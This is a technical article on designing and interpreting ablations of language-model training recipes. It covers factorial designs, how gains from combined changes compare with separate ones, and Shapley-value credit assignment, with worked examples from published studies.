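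Extra runs can go towards new seeds or new combinations. *Regular Two-Level Factorial Designs*, a guide from the design-software company Stat-Ease, advises against replicating a fractional factorial. Sengupta's study could have used its 32 runs to cover all 32 combinations once. The main effects and pairwise contrasts would have had the same standard error, and pairwise and three-way interactions would no longer have shared columns. The developer could also have run one half with each seed, so that the average difference between seeds would be mixed up only with the five-way interaction. However, repetition exposed the error in Lenth's estimate. A reasonable compromise is to run one half, then the other, and repeat two or three configurations to measure noise.

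Not every recipe fits a two-level design:

- When one change is less important than the rest, the developer can test it in fewer combinations. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), on a recommendation model, uses all eight combinations of three changes and adds a fourth only to the best and most informative ones.
- When settings have more than two values, software can pick a subset. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) selects 242 of 30,720 combinations this way, at the price of partial correlations between some pairwise and three-way terms.
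- When only a fixed number of changes can be active at once, ordinary factorials are impossible. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, construct designs for this case that balance how often each pair appears together.

A faulty component also does more damage in a factorial. Sengupta found that an early version of the normalisation code let the model use information from the next token, which made the loss falsely low. Such a fault would spoil only one configuration in a one-at-a-time ablation, but in a factorial it would affect half the runs and, through them, the estimates for other changes. A reinforcement learning run that collapses also distorts these estimates, because its score enters every contrast. Each change is worth testing by itself for a few steps before the full set starts.

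### Following up a suspected pair

When a contrast looks interesting, a few extra runs can show whether the suspected pair of changes is responsible. Sengupta's contrast of +0.0116 could come from the interaction between the gate and Muon, or from the three-way interaction of normalisation, experts and the hybrid. Testing the gate and Muon inside the full recipe takes four configurations. The design already includes the recipe with all five changes and the recipe with both the gate and Muon removed, so the extra runs would be one with only the gate removed and one with only Muon removed.

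Running each with two seeds takes four new runs. If the interaction between the gate and Muon is responsible, the interaction contrast should be about twice 0.0116, or 0.023, with a standard error of about 0.005. If the three-way interaction is responsible, the contrast should be close to zero. Higher-order interactions could still shift the result, but it would measure how the gate and Muon interact in the recipe a developer would use. The same runs would also show whether to keep the gate.

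When one change seems to interact with several others, Box and Hunter suggest a broader follow-up that repeats the original fraction with the signs of that change reversed. The combined runs separate that change's main effect and all its pairwise interactions from all other main effects and pairwise interactions.

### The objection from cost

Researchers in other fields have long complained about the resources that factorial experiments require. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* describes a "fallacy of factorial design", in which the method is clear in principle but each new factor multiplies the number of trials until the experiment becomes impractical. This objection is serious for large language models. At the 16,000 GPU-hours per run used in ScaleRL's second stage, six configurations take 96,000 GPU-hours, a half fraction of five changes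 takes 256,000, and a full factorial takes 512,000.

The usual argument for factorial experiments is that they need fewer observations than separate experiments for the same precision. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of any one component. Testing the components in seven separate trials with the same power would have taken about 4,400 people.

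This reply works for model training if the developer was going to repeat runs anyway. Testing six one-at-a-time configurations with three seeds each takes 18 runs. A half fraction would take 16, estimate main effects more precisely, and cover the interactions too. The reply does not help a developer who can do only six runs in total, because each condition needs at least one complete training run, whereas a clinical trial can spread its participants thinly over many conditions.

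At large scale, it is more practical to run the factorial on a smaller model and reserve large-model runs for the decisions it leaves open. The small factorial can suggest which pairs of changes interact, but each suspected pair still needs the four-configuration paired test on the large model, because a contrast can change sign with model size, as one did on Twenty Questions.

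## Separate and combined gains in language model pretraining

Pretraining losses are less noisy than most fine-tuning scores. They also let researchers measure changes as different as a new optimiser and a new activation function in the same unit, the computation each saves. Researchers can then use the separate gains to predict the combined gain, and check the prediction.

### Compute-equivalent gain

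The compute-equivalent gain of a change is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given loss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out how to calculate it. If a model trained with the change uses computation $C$, and a model without the change would need an estimated $C'$ to perform equally well, the gain is $C'/C$, provided that both models train as efficiently as possible.

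The gains from independent changes multiply. Suppose a baseline needs 60 units of computation, change A halves the computation any recipe needs, and change B cuts it to a third. Adding A lowers the requirement to 30 units, and then adding B lowers it to 10, so the combined gain is 2 × 3 = 6, not 2 + 3 = 5. The logarithms of the gains add, so independent changes have an interaction contrast of zero in log computation.

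They do not have a contrast of exactly zero in loss. Loss usually falls with computation along a curve such as

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss that would remain with unlimited computation. A change with a gain of $g$ has the same effect as multiplying $C$ by $g$, so it multiplies the reducible part of the loss by $g^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.093$, a twofold gain lowers that part by only 6%, a threefold gain lowers it by 10%, and the two together lower it by 15%.

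With exponents this small, small errors in loss become large errors in estimated computation. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated computation. A slightly unlucky run or a badly chosen learning rate can therefore be mistaken for a substantial interaction.

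### A measured gain of 7.9 against a predicted 21.7

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that figure to particular changes. They started with a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) and replaced one component at a time with an older one. For each variant, they measured the computation needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest all the variants could reach.

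| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The first four gains multiply to 3.43, and a further few per cent from the schedule brings the product to the published 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro" Transformer with all the older components at once, and also trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before the Transformer. For these comparisons they trained models of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve of loss against computation to each family.

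| Comparison | Predicted by multiplying | Measured from fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 |

On a log scale, the measured gain over the LSTM is about two thirds of the predicted gain ($\ln 7.9 / \ln 21.7 = 0.67$). This share makes the changes look more independent than they were, because it includes the large step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, which was predicted almost correctly. The prediction multiplies the five small gains by the gain from that step, which must be about 6.1 ($21.7/3.55$), and the measured figures imply 5.9 ($7.9/1.33$). Almost the whole shortfall therefore comes from the changes made after the Transformer, which delivered only 23% of their predicted gain on a log scale. The second row repeats the shortfall in the first, so it is not separate evidence of an interaction.

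Gundlach and colleagues measure each single gain by removing one component from a modern recipe, so the "sub-multiplicative" gains they report imply that the components reinforce each other, although the term could suggest that they overlap. For two changes, the interaction contrast is the sum of the log gains lost by removing each one separately, minus the log gain of the pair. The contrast is therefore positive when the product of the single gains is higher than the combined gain. This fits the paper's analogy that a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

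Adding the changes one at a time to the old recipe would then have understated their combined gain. If only pairwise interactions matter, the figures of 3.55 and 1.33 imply that the gains from adding each change alone to the Retro Transformer would multiply to about 0.5, so on balance the changes would have wasted computation. Training the Retro Transformer with each newer component in turn would test this directly.

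### The choice of loss threshold

The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM depends heavily on the loss at which one measures it. It is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 but about 29 at a loss of 4.4, because the fitted exponent is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gap widens as computation grows. The predicted gain of 21.7 holds only at a loss of 5.3, because some of the variants with a single older component could not reach a lower loss. Comparing it with the 29 would therefore be invalid, and would make the gains look better than multiplicative.

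The 7.9 and the 21.7 refer to the same loss but were measured differently. The single gains come from one model size, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The combined gains come from curves fitted across many sizes, with 40 tokens per parameter and a more thorough search for learning rates. The curves start at about $10^{16}$ operations, but the modern Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 after about $10^{15}$, so the combined gains are extrapolations below the fitted range.

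A footnote in the paper gives gains read from individual training curves. By this measure, the gain from the Retro to the modern Transformer is 2.7 instead of 1.33, and the gain over the LSTM is 5.9 instead of 7.9. At 2.7, the post-Transformer changes produce 78% of the predicted log gain instead of 23%. The same pairwise calculation then gives single additions a combined gain of about 2, which seems more plausible for changes that developers adopted over several years. The experiment supports some reinforcement between the components, but the effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

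These models are also tiny. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets and estimated a gain of 2.6 from the changes whose benefit they treat as independent of scale, about twice the 1.33 they measured at a loss of 5.3.

### Changes that only work together

Geiping and Goldstein (2022), in *Cramming*, give a much clearer example of changes reinforcing each other. They asked how good a language model they could train on a single graphics processor in one day. They started from BERT, a 2018 model that learns to fill in masked words, and changed its architecture, training settings and data. To find out which changes mattered, they reverted each group to the original BERT recipe. The scores are averages on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

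| Architecture | Training settings | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 52.2 |
| New | Original | 50.2 |
| Original | New | 27.7 |
| New | New | 78.6 |

The new architecture alone loses 2 points and the new training settings alone lose 24.5, but together they gain 26.4, an interaction contrast of +52.9 points. The first row also used the original data, so this is not quite a clean four-run test. But restoring the original data in the full recipe lost only 1.3 points, far less than the contrast.

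Geiping and Goldstein trace the interaction to two components, an aggressive learning-rate schedule in the new training settings and an architecture that normalises activations before each layer. The schedule works only with this pre-normalisation, which stabilises training enough to permit larger steps but brings little benefit by itself. The model with the new settings and the old architecture scored zero on three tasks, and its average was below the 45.5 of a BERT model with no pretraining, so training had evidently failed. The contrast is good evidence that the schedule depends on pre-normalisation, but its size mostly reflects how badly a failed run scores.

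Once a recipe had the essential architecture and training changes, the rest mattered much less. With only minimal training changes, such as no dropout and a learning rate that falls to zero by the end of the day, the model scored 78.1. With the new training settings and only minimal architecture changes, including pre-normalisation, it scored 76.7. A few components caused nearly all of the interaction, which a developer would have missed by treating "architecture" and "training" as indivisible groups.

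### Published improvements in a shared codebase

A change can also fail because its benefit depended on the recipe its inventors tested it in. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of published changes in one codebase, with a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most made no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, added parameters, slowed the model down, or were originally developed in the same codebase.

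Fedus and colleagues checked whether faulty reimplementation could explain the results by asking the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct. A stronger objection is that the study kept the training settings fixed, which favours the baseline if those settings already suit it.

Even successful changes produced different gains in different recipes. RMSNorm improved both quality and speed in this codebase, and Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.09, but Geiping and Goldstein found no benefit. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.44 for rotary encoding, but in the one-day BERT recipe it slowed training enough to cancel a small improvement.

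### Optimisers against a tuned baseline

AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for pretraining, and developers of other optimisers have often reported that theirs reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning AdamW as carefully as the others.

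Their search changed one setting at a time, accepted a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no single change helped. They ran it separately for each optimiser because good values differ: the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Like RainbowPO's greedy tuning, this search can miss gains that require changing several settings together, but it is far more thorough than the usual practice of giving every optimiser the same values.

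Raising only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW baseline made training up to twice as fast for 100-million-parameter models. No alternative optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a tuned AdamW. A developer who combines tuning with a new optimiser should therefore expect a speedup of at most about 2.8 times, not the 4 times obtained by multiplying the twofold gain from tuning by a published twofold gain from the optimiser. The two gains overlap because much of the published gain came from making up for the baseline's low learning rate, which tuning also corrects.

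The advantage also shrank with size, from 1.4 times for the smallest models to about 1.1 times for those with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, no longer improved benchmark scores, averaging 66.98 compared with 67.15 for AdamW. A fitted curve predicts that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues dispute the decline. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as models grow, and with these rules Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. A similar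 check for Muon would help settle the dispute. Both studies put the speedup well below 2 times and show that its size depends on tuning.

Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimisers can change late in training, as the learning rate falls. A developer who compares half-finished runs may therefore choose the wrong optimiser, and then test every later change in a recipe built around it.

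### Small gains that roughly added up

The gain from combining changes is sometimes close to the sum of their separate gains. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) tested four architecture changes on a 70-million-parameter model. Added separately, they lowered the training loss by 0.020, 0.013, 0.012 and 0.002, a total of 0.047, and combined they lowered it by 0.053.

Grigorev attributes the extra 0.006 to synergy, but the evidence for that is weak. A second table in the same paper gives the combined improvement as 0.047, exactly the sum of the separate ones. The baseline loss also differs between the tables, at 3.247 in the first and 3.297 in the second, and this difference is about eight times as large as the extra 0.006. It is safer to conclude that the gains are nearly additive, which agrees with most of the fitted effects in Sengupta's factorial experiment. For gains this small, adding losses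 and multiplying compute-equivalent gains give almost the same result.

*OmniOpt* (2026) tests two refinements of Muon, one to how it scales the learning rate and one to its momentum. On a standard Transformer with 350 million parameters, the learning-rate refinement alone lowered perplexity from 16.60 to 16.52, the momentum refinement alone lowered it to 16.57, and the two together lowered it to 16.51. If the separate gains had been fully additive, perplexity would have fallen to 16.49. Each refinement also helped on Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design that Sengupta tested, but the paper reports that the gains were no longer additive there. Differences of a few hundredths in perplexity would need repeated runs to confirm, so the contrast between the two architectures is suggestive at most.

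### Records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The longest public sequence of combined changes comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The baseline took 45 minutes. By June 2026 an AI research system had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), a page that collects posts on AI research. That is about 35 times as fast as the baseline.

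*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the competition's early records. A tuned learning rate and rotary encodings cut training time from 45 to 31.4 minutes, and Muon, which came out of the competition, then cut it to 24.9. That 1.26x speedup is close to the 1.3x that Wen and colleagues measured for Muon on models of about the same size. In both cases, Muon was compared with an already tuned baseline.

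Some records come from faster software rather than better learning, so these speedups are not strictly compute-equivalent gains. But *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used AI tools to estimate the number of operations behind each record, and found that savings in operations tracked savings in time well.

The speedrun is good evidence that one recipe can combine dozens of improvements, but not that their separate gains multiply. Each entrant starts from the current record, so the successive gains always combine to the total, as in a cumulative ablation, however strongly the changes interact. The competition also excludes any idea that doesn't help the current recipe, even if it would have helped an earlier one. This filter is useful to a developer who wants a fast recipe, because each addition needs to help when it is added, but its gain doesn't need to match the one in the original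 paper.

### Whether entrants retested earlier changes

Entrants did revisit some earlier choices. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of the period when the record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds, describes several cases:

- One entrant removed the first feed-forward layer, after an ablation showed that it mattered least of all such layers, and added training steps to make up part of the loss.
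- Skip connections, which carry information past several layers, had started training with the same weight as the main pathway. A gate that starts at 0.18 replaced that weight. It made early training worse but the final result better.
- A more accurate calculation replaced the original one inside Muon.

These repairs targeted components that someone already suspected. The account does not describe removing each earlier change from the latest recipe in turn, so parts of the recipe may be redundant. It does give rough estimates of the time saved by each of 16 changes. These add up to 28 seconds, while the record fell by 35 to 40 seconds. Interactions could explain the gap, but unlisted tuning or imprecise estimates would explain it equally well.

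Automated search makes retesting easier. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents work on the speedrun and released logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at searching for better settings and combining methods, but struggled to find new ideas and depended on human records to keep improving. Other AI contributions have been small. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making the code more efficient, and credits two earlier AI systems with speedups of 0.9% and 1.3%.

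An automated search with this many runs needs a safeguard against changes that score well by chance. If an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, the best will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and accepting it means building the next round on a gain that does not exist. Repeating each winner with new seeds before accepting it removes most of this error. Periodically removing old components would catch changes that have since become redundant.

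### Gains at larger scale

Several speedrun changes have proved useful in larger models. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who develops a larger open training project called nanochat, as saying that many of nanochat's recent improvements came from the speedrun. With these improvements, nanochat beat the benchmark score of OpenAI's GPT-2 after 3.04 hours on eight H100 processors, about a hundred times as long as a record speedrun took at the time. The Chinese company Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters.

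These cases show that the changes remained usable, but not that their gains stayed the same size. Karpathy's comparison with the original GPT-2 also includes seven years of improvements in hardware and data. Grigorev's comparison is more direct, although it tests a package of architecture and optimiser changes together. The package lowered training loss by 5.2% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 4.5% in one with 430 million.

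More computation can also turn a helpful component into a harmful one. Geiping and Goldstein capped the gradient's size to stabilise their one-day recipe. Given 16 times as much computation, the same recipe scored 79.8 on GLUE with the cap and 80.6 without it.

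## Dividing credit among changes with Shapley values

In a cumulative list of improvements, such as the NanoGPT records, the gain credited to each change depends on when it was added. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging the score a change adds over every possible order of adding the changes. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an ablation, the players are the training changes, and a combination's winnings are its gain over the baseline.

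### The formula and the four axioms

Let $v(S)$ be the gain over the baseline from using the set of changes $S$, so that $v(\emptyset)=0$. With $n$ changes, the Shapley value of change $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ \text{without}\ i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is what change $i$ adds to a recipe that already has the changes in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly those changes come before $i$. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through an example with three players and six orders. Player 1 adds 7 in the four orders where it comes first or second, and 2 in the two orders where it comes last, so its Shapley value is $(4\times7+2\times2)/6$, or about 5.3.

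The usual ablations each measure part of the Shapley average. A one-at-a-time ablation measures what a change adds when it comes first, a leave-one-out ablation measures what it adds when it comes last, and a cumulative ablation measures what each change adds in a single order. With $n$ changes, each change is equally likely to come at any position, so the first and last positions each have a weight of $1/n$. Together they have all the weight when there are two changes, but only 40% when there are five.

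Shapley proved that this formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the total gain.
- **Symmetry:** two changes that add the same amount to every combination of the others have equal values.
- **Null player:** a change that never affects the score has a value of zero.
- **Linearity:** if the final score is the sum of two scores, each change's value is the sum of its values for those two scores.

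Because Shapley values are linear, a developer who averages several benchmark scores can find a change's value for the average score by averaging its values for each benchmark. This does not work for a geometric mean, and values calculated from accuracy do not convert into values for log error.

### A worked example from RainbowPO

RainbowPO's tests of length normalisation and reference mixing provide all four scores needed for two changes. With GPT-4 as the judge, they give these values:

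| Change | Gain if added first | Gain if added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.39 | +7.27 | 4.83 |
| Reference mixing | −1.70 | +3.18 | 0.74 |

The two Shapley values add up to 5.57 points, the gain from using both changes, as the efficiency property requires. But mixing's value of 0.74 points is an average, and adding mixing did not produce that exact gain in any recipe.

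With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the Shapley values are about 2.4 for length normalisation and 1.7 for mixing. Mixing therefore gets 42% of the credit under this judge, compared with 13% under the other.

The values also depend on which changes the calculation includes. Zhao and colleagues published GPT-4 scores for all eight combinations of length normalisation, mixing and contextual scaling, although two runs, including the full recipe, used a different warm-up. When contextual scaling is included, mixing's value rises from 0.74 to 2.6, because mixing also helped when added to contextual scaling. Length normalisation gets 4.8 and contextual scaling gets 2.3. These values use the lower of the two published scores for the combination of length normalisation and contextual scaling. With the higher score, mixing's value falls to 1.1 and contextual scaling's rises to 3.1.

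### Equal values for very different pairs

Three invented pairs of changes illustrate information that a Shapley value can omit. The first and third also appeared in the earlier comparison of ablation designs.

| Pair | Each alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Lost by dropping one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate fixes | +10 | +10 | 5 | 0 |
| Independent changes | +5 | +10 | 5 | 5 |
| Changes that need each other | 0 | +10 | 5 | 10 |

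Every change has a Shapley value of 5, but dropping one loses none of the gain in the first pair and all of it in the third. The values are the same because each averages the gain from adding a change first and the gain from adding it last, while the interaction appears only in the difference between those two gains.

A positive value also does not guarantee that a change helps the final recipe. With Llama as the judge, a constant margin raised DPO's score by 1.23 points on its own but lowered it by 0.38 when length normalisation was already in place, so the margin's Shapley value is +0.43. These differences are small enough to be noise, but the same pattern could occur with larger ones.

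### Möbius terms and interaction indices

Möbius terms keep each interaction separate. The term for a set of changes $T$ is the part of the gain that appears only when all of them are present:

$$m(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S).$$

The Möbius term for a single change is its gain over the baseline. For two changes, it is the interaction contrast, and for three, it is the amount by which the third change alters the contrast between the other two. A combination's gain is the sum of the terms for every set of changes within it, so the Möbius terms preserve all the information in the original scores.

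The Shapley value splits each term equally among the changes involved:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ \text{containing}\ i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

In the two-change RainbowPO example, the terms are +2.39 for length normalisation, −1.70 for mixing and +4.88 for their interaction. Each change gets half the interaction, or 2.44 points. This raises mixing's value from −1.70 to +0.74, so its credit is positive only because of its interaction with length normalisation.

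A change's main effect in a full factorial experiment is closely related to its Shapley value. Both include half of each pairwise term, but the main effect includes only a quarter of each three-way term, while the Shapley value includes a third. If no interaction involves more than two changes, the main effects equal the Shapley values. Otherwise, the main effects need not add up to the total gain. In Sengupta's experiment with five changes to small language models, the main effects on the first seed add up to a gain of 0.199 nats, while the five changes together gained about 0.22. Shapley values would distribute the missing 0.02 among the changes.

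Shapley interaction indices are a compromise between one number per change and a separate term for every combination. The researcher chooses the size of the largest group to report. A maximum size of one gives the ordinary Shapley values, and a maximum of $n$ gives the Möbius terms. In a common version for pairs, the index is the interaction contrast between two changes, averaged over the possible combinations of the other changes. It is positive if the two changes reinforce each other on average and negative if they overlap. Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) used these indices in *HyperSHAP* to study training settings such as the learning rate. They found many interactions among larger groups of settings, but interactions among at most three settings were enough to reproduce most of the variation in scores.

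### Credit for four roles in search agents

*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) applied this arithmetic to the behaviour of search agents, not to training changes. A search agent is a language model that answers questions by looking up information. The agents had four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and writing the final answer. Reinforcement learning had raised their accuracy by up to 32 points, and the researchers wanted to know which roles had improved.

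For each of the 16 combinations, the trained model performed some of the roles and the untrained model performed the rest, taking turns within a single attempt at each question. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The table breaks down the Shapley value of the trained model's reasoning on Natural Questions (NQ) for two models trained with GRPO.

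| Accuracy points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reasoning alone | +18.8 | +0.1 |
| Half of its two-role terms | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| A third of its three-role terms | +2.9 | +3.8 |
| A quarter of the four-role term | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Shapley value of reasoning | 20.6 | 10.3 |
| Total gain from all four roles | 29.4 | 31.6 |

Trained reasoning was useful on its own on Qwen but gained almost nothing alone on Llama, where its Shapley value of 10.3 comes from combinations with other roles. Its largest interaction on Llama, at +8.8 points, is with the trained decision to search or answer, which lowered accuracy by 2.5 points when used alone.

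The published terms also show that these effects depend on which model fills the other roles. On Llama, the interaction contrast between reasoning and decisions is 8.8 points when the untrained model writes the queries and answers, and 22.6 when the trained model writes them. The Shapley interaction index for the pair is about 15.2. Even on Qwen, trained reasoning adds 18.8 points when it is added first and 24.5 when it is added last, so its contribution is not fully independent of the other roles.

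The roles can also overlap. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, the four roles' separate gains on NQ add up to 34.6 points, but together the roles gain only 19.5. All six pairwise terms are negative. The Shapley values are all positive, from 0.9 to 7.6, and do not show this overlap.

Chandradevan and colleagues report about one point of variation when they rerun the same model. If that is the standard deviation of each score and the scores vary independently, the standard error is about 0.6 points for a Shapley value, 2 for a two-role term, 2.8 for a three-role term and 4 for the four-role term. The +8.8 interaction on Llama clearly exceeds this noise, but the four-role terms for the four models examined in detail, the largest of which is −4.1, exceed it by little, if at all. These standard errors exclude variation between training runs, because each model was trained only once.

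The division of credit also depends on how the researchers scored answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on NQ, the role of writing the final answer received 38% of the credit under exact matching but −5% under more lenient scoring, so most of its apparent improvement came from following the expected format. An ablation of a fine-tuning recipe could similarly give too much credit to a change that mainly teaches the model a benchmark's answer format.

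### The number of training runs

CO-GRAFT swaps roles between two existing models, so it needs no retraining, but Shapley values for training changes require a separate model for every combination. Five changes need 32 runs and seven need 128, as in a full factorial experiment. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes a similar problem for individual training examples, where measuring what an example contributes to a set requires training one model with it and another without it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method avoids rapidly growing computing time in every case.

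Sampling some of the possible orders and averaging each change's gains over them can reduce the number of runs. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over repeated samples. Each new order of $n$ changes takes at most $n-1$ new runs, because every order shares the same baseline and full recipe. Ten orders of seven changes therefore take at most 62 runs instead of 128. For five changes, ten orders could cover nearly all 32 combinations, so sampling would save little.

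Rozemberczki and colleagues describe a refinement that pairs each sampled order with its reverse. If interactions involve at most two changes, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. Whichever of two changes is added later is credited with their interaction, so averaging the two orders gives each change half. The two orders take $2n$ runs in total. A developer who already has a cumulative table for five changes would need only four more runs to add the reverse order.

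The published CO-GRAFT terms show that averaging over one order and its reverse can misassign credit when three or more changes interact. On Qwen2.5-3B, the order (reasoning, decision, query, answer) and its reverse give estimates within 1.6 points of the exact values. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same two orders credit decision with 1.6 points instead of 5.8, and reasoning with 12.9 instead of 10.3. The estimates still add up to the total gain, so checking their sum would not reveal the errors.

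Averaging each change's one-at-a-time and leave-one-out results also gives the exact Shapley values if interactions involve at most two changes. With three or more changes, this takes $2n+2$ runs, slightly more than an order and its reverse. However, it can reveal larger interactions, because without them the averages would add up to the total gain. On Llama they add up to 40.7 points, but the actual gain was 31.6. A match would not rule out larger interactions, because they could cancel.

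For five changes, the 16-run half fraction is another option. If only main effects and pairwise interactions matter, its main effects equal the Shapley values, and a researcher can report the interactions alongside them.

Researchers have also found ways to avoid training so many models when dividing credit among training examples. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replaces fine-tuning with a regression that takes much less compute and reuses one table of similarities between examples. This method has no obvious counterpart for training changes that alter the loss or the optimiser.

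### Seed noise in Shapley values

A Shapley value averages many differences, so it is less noisy than any one of them. But Shapley values overall use the baseline and the full recipe more heavily than the other runs. With five changes, these two runs each have a weight of one fifth in every Shapley value.

Suppose each combination has one run, and scores vary independently between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of a Shapley value is then

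$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}.$$

| Changes | Runs | Standard error of a Shapley value | Standard error of a main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $1.00\sigma$ | $1.00\sigma$ |
| 3 | 8 | $0.75\sigma$ | $0.71\sigma$ |
| 5 | 32 | $0.46\sigma$ | $0.35\sigma$ |
| 7 | 128 | $0.32\sigma$ | $0.18\sigma$ |

In RainbowPO, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.75 points. If these errors were independent, the two-change Shapley values would have the same standard error. Mixing's value of 0.74 would then be about one standard error from zero, and length normalisation's value of 4.83 would be more than six away.

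A lucky score for the full recipe inflates every Shapley value, but less than it inflates the results of a leave-one-out ablation. With five changes, one extra point adds 0.2 points to each Shapley value and 1 point to each leave-one-out result. A baseline score that is one point too low also adds 0.2 points to each Shapley value, so repeating the full-recipe and baseline runs is a good use of extra computation.

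Percentages add another problem because they divide by a noisy total gain. A change worth 1 point gets 50% of the credit for a 2-point gain, but it gets 100% if noise reduces the total to 1 point and the change's value stays the same. Chandradevan and colleagues do not report percentages when the total gain is below 4 points. Even without noise, percentages can be negative or exceed 100%.

### Shapley values in published ablations

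Researchers rarely use Shapley values in ablations of training recipes. The survey by Rozemberczki and colleagues covers input features, training data, groups of models and cooperating agents, but does not list training recipes among its main applications. None of the reinforcement learning or preference-tuning ablations discussed earlier reports Shapley values.

In an example from biology, *SaSi* (Adethya, Mantha and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to locate particles in three-dimensional images of cells, using only a few labelled particles. The paper examines three components. Self-supervised pretraining learns from unlabelled parts of the image. Volume infill creates training examples with more particles. Consistency guidance trains the model to give matching predictions when an image is rotated or shifted.

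The Shapley values were 0.095 for volume infill and 0.013 for consistency guidance, measured in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed particles and false detections. These are averages over experiments with 3, 5 and 10 labelled particles of each type. The paper does not report a value for pretraining. If the recipe without any of the three components scored the same as the paper's baseline, pretraining's value would be about 0.03, more than twice that of consistency guidance. This estimate is rough because the researchers also changed the loss function.

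Adethya and colleagues conclude that volume infill and consistency guidance complement each other. Positive Shapley values are not enough to support this, since two duplicate fixes would also have positive values. The eight separate scores would show whether the components overlap or reinforce each other, but the paper reports only weighted averages of them. The results also have no error bars, and the researchers attribute irregular scores in the baseline methods to the choice of the few labelled particles. The small value for consistency guidance could therefore be noise.

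HyperSHAP is closer to a fine-tuning ablation because it treats individual training settings as the players. Wever and colleagues define two calculations and apply both to a Transformer language model. The first switches each setting from its default to a chosen value, and the learning rate received most of the credit. The second finds the best score a developer could reach by tuning only some of the settings. Here the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum were equally important and had a negative interaction, because tuning either one could bring a similar improvement.

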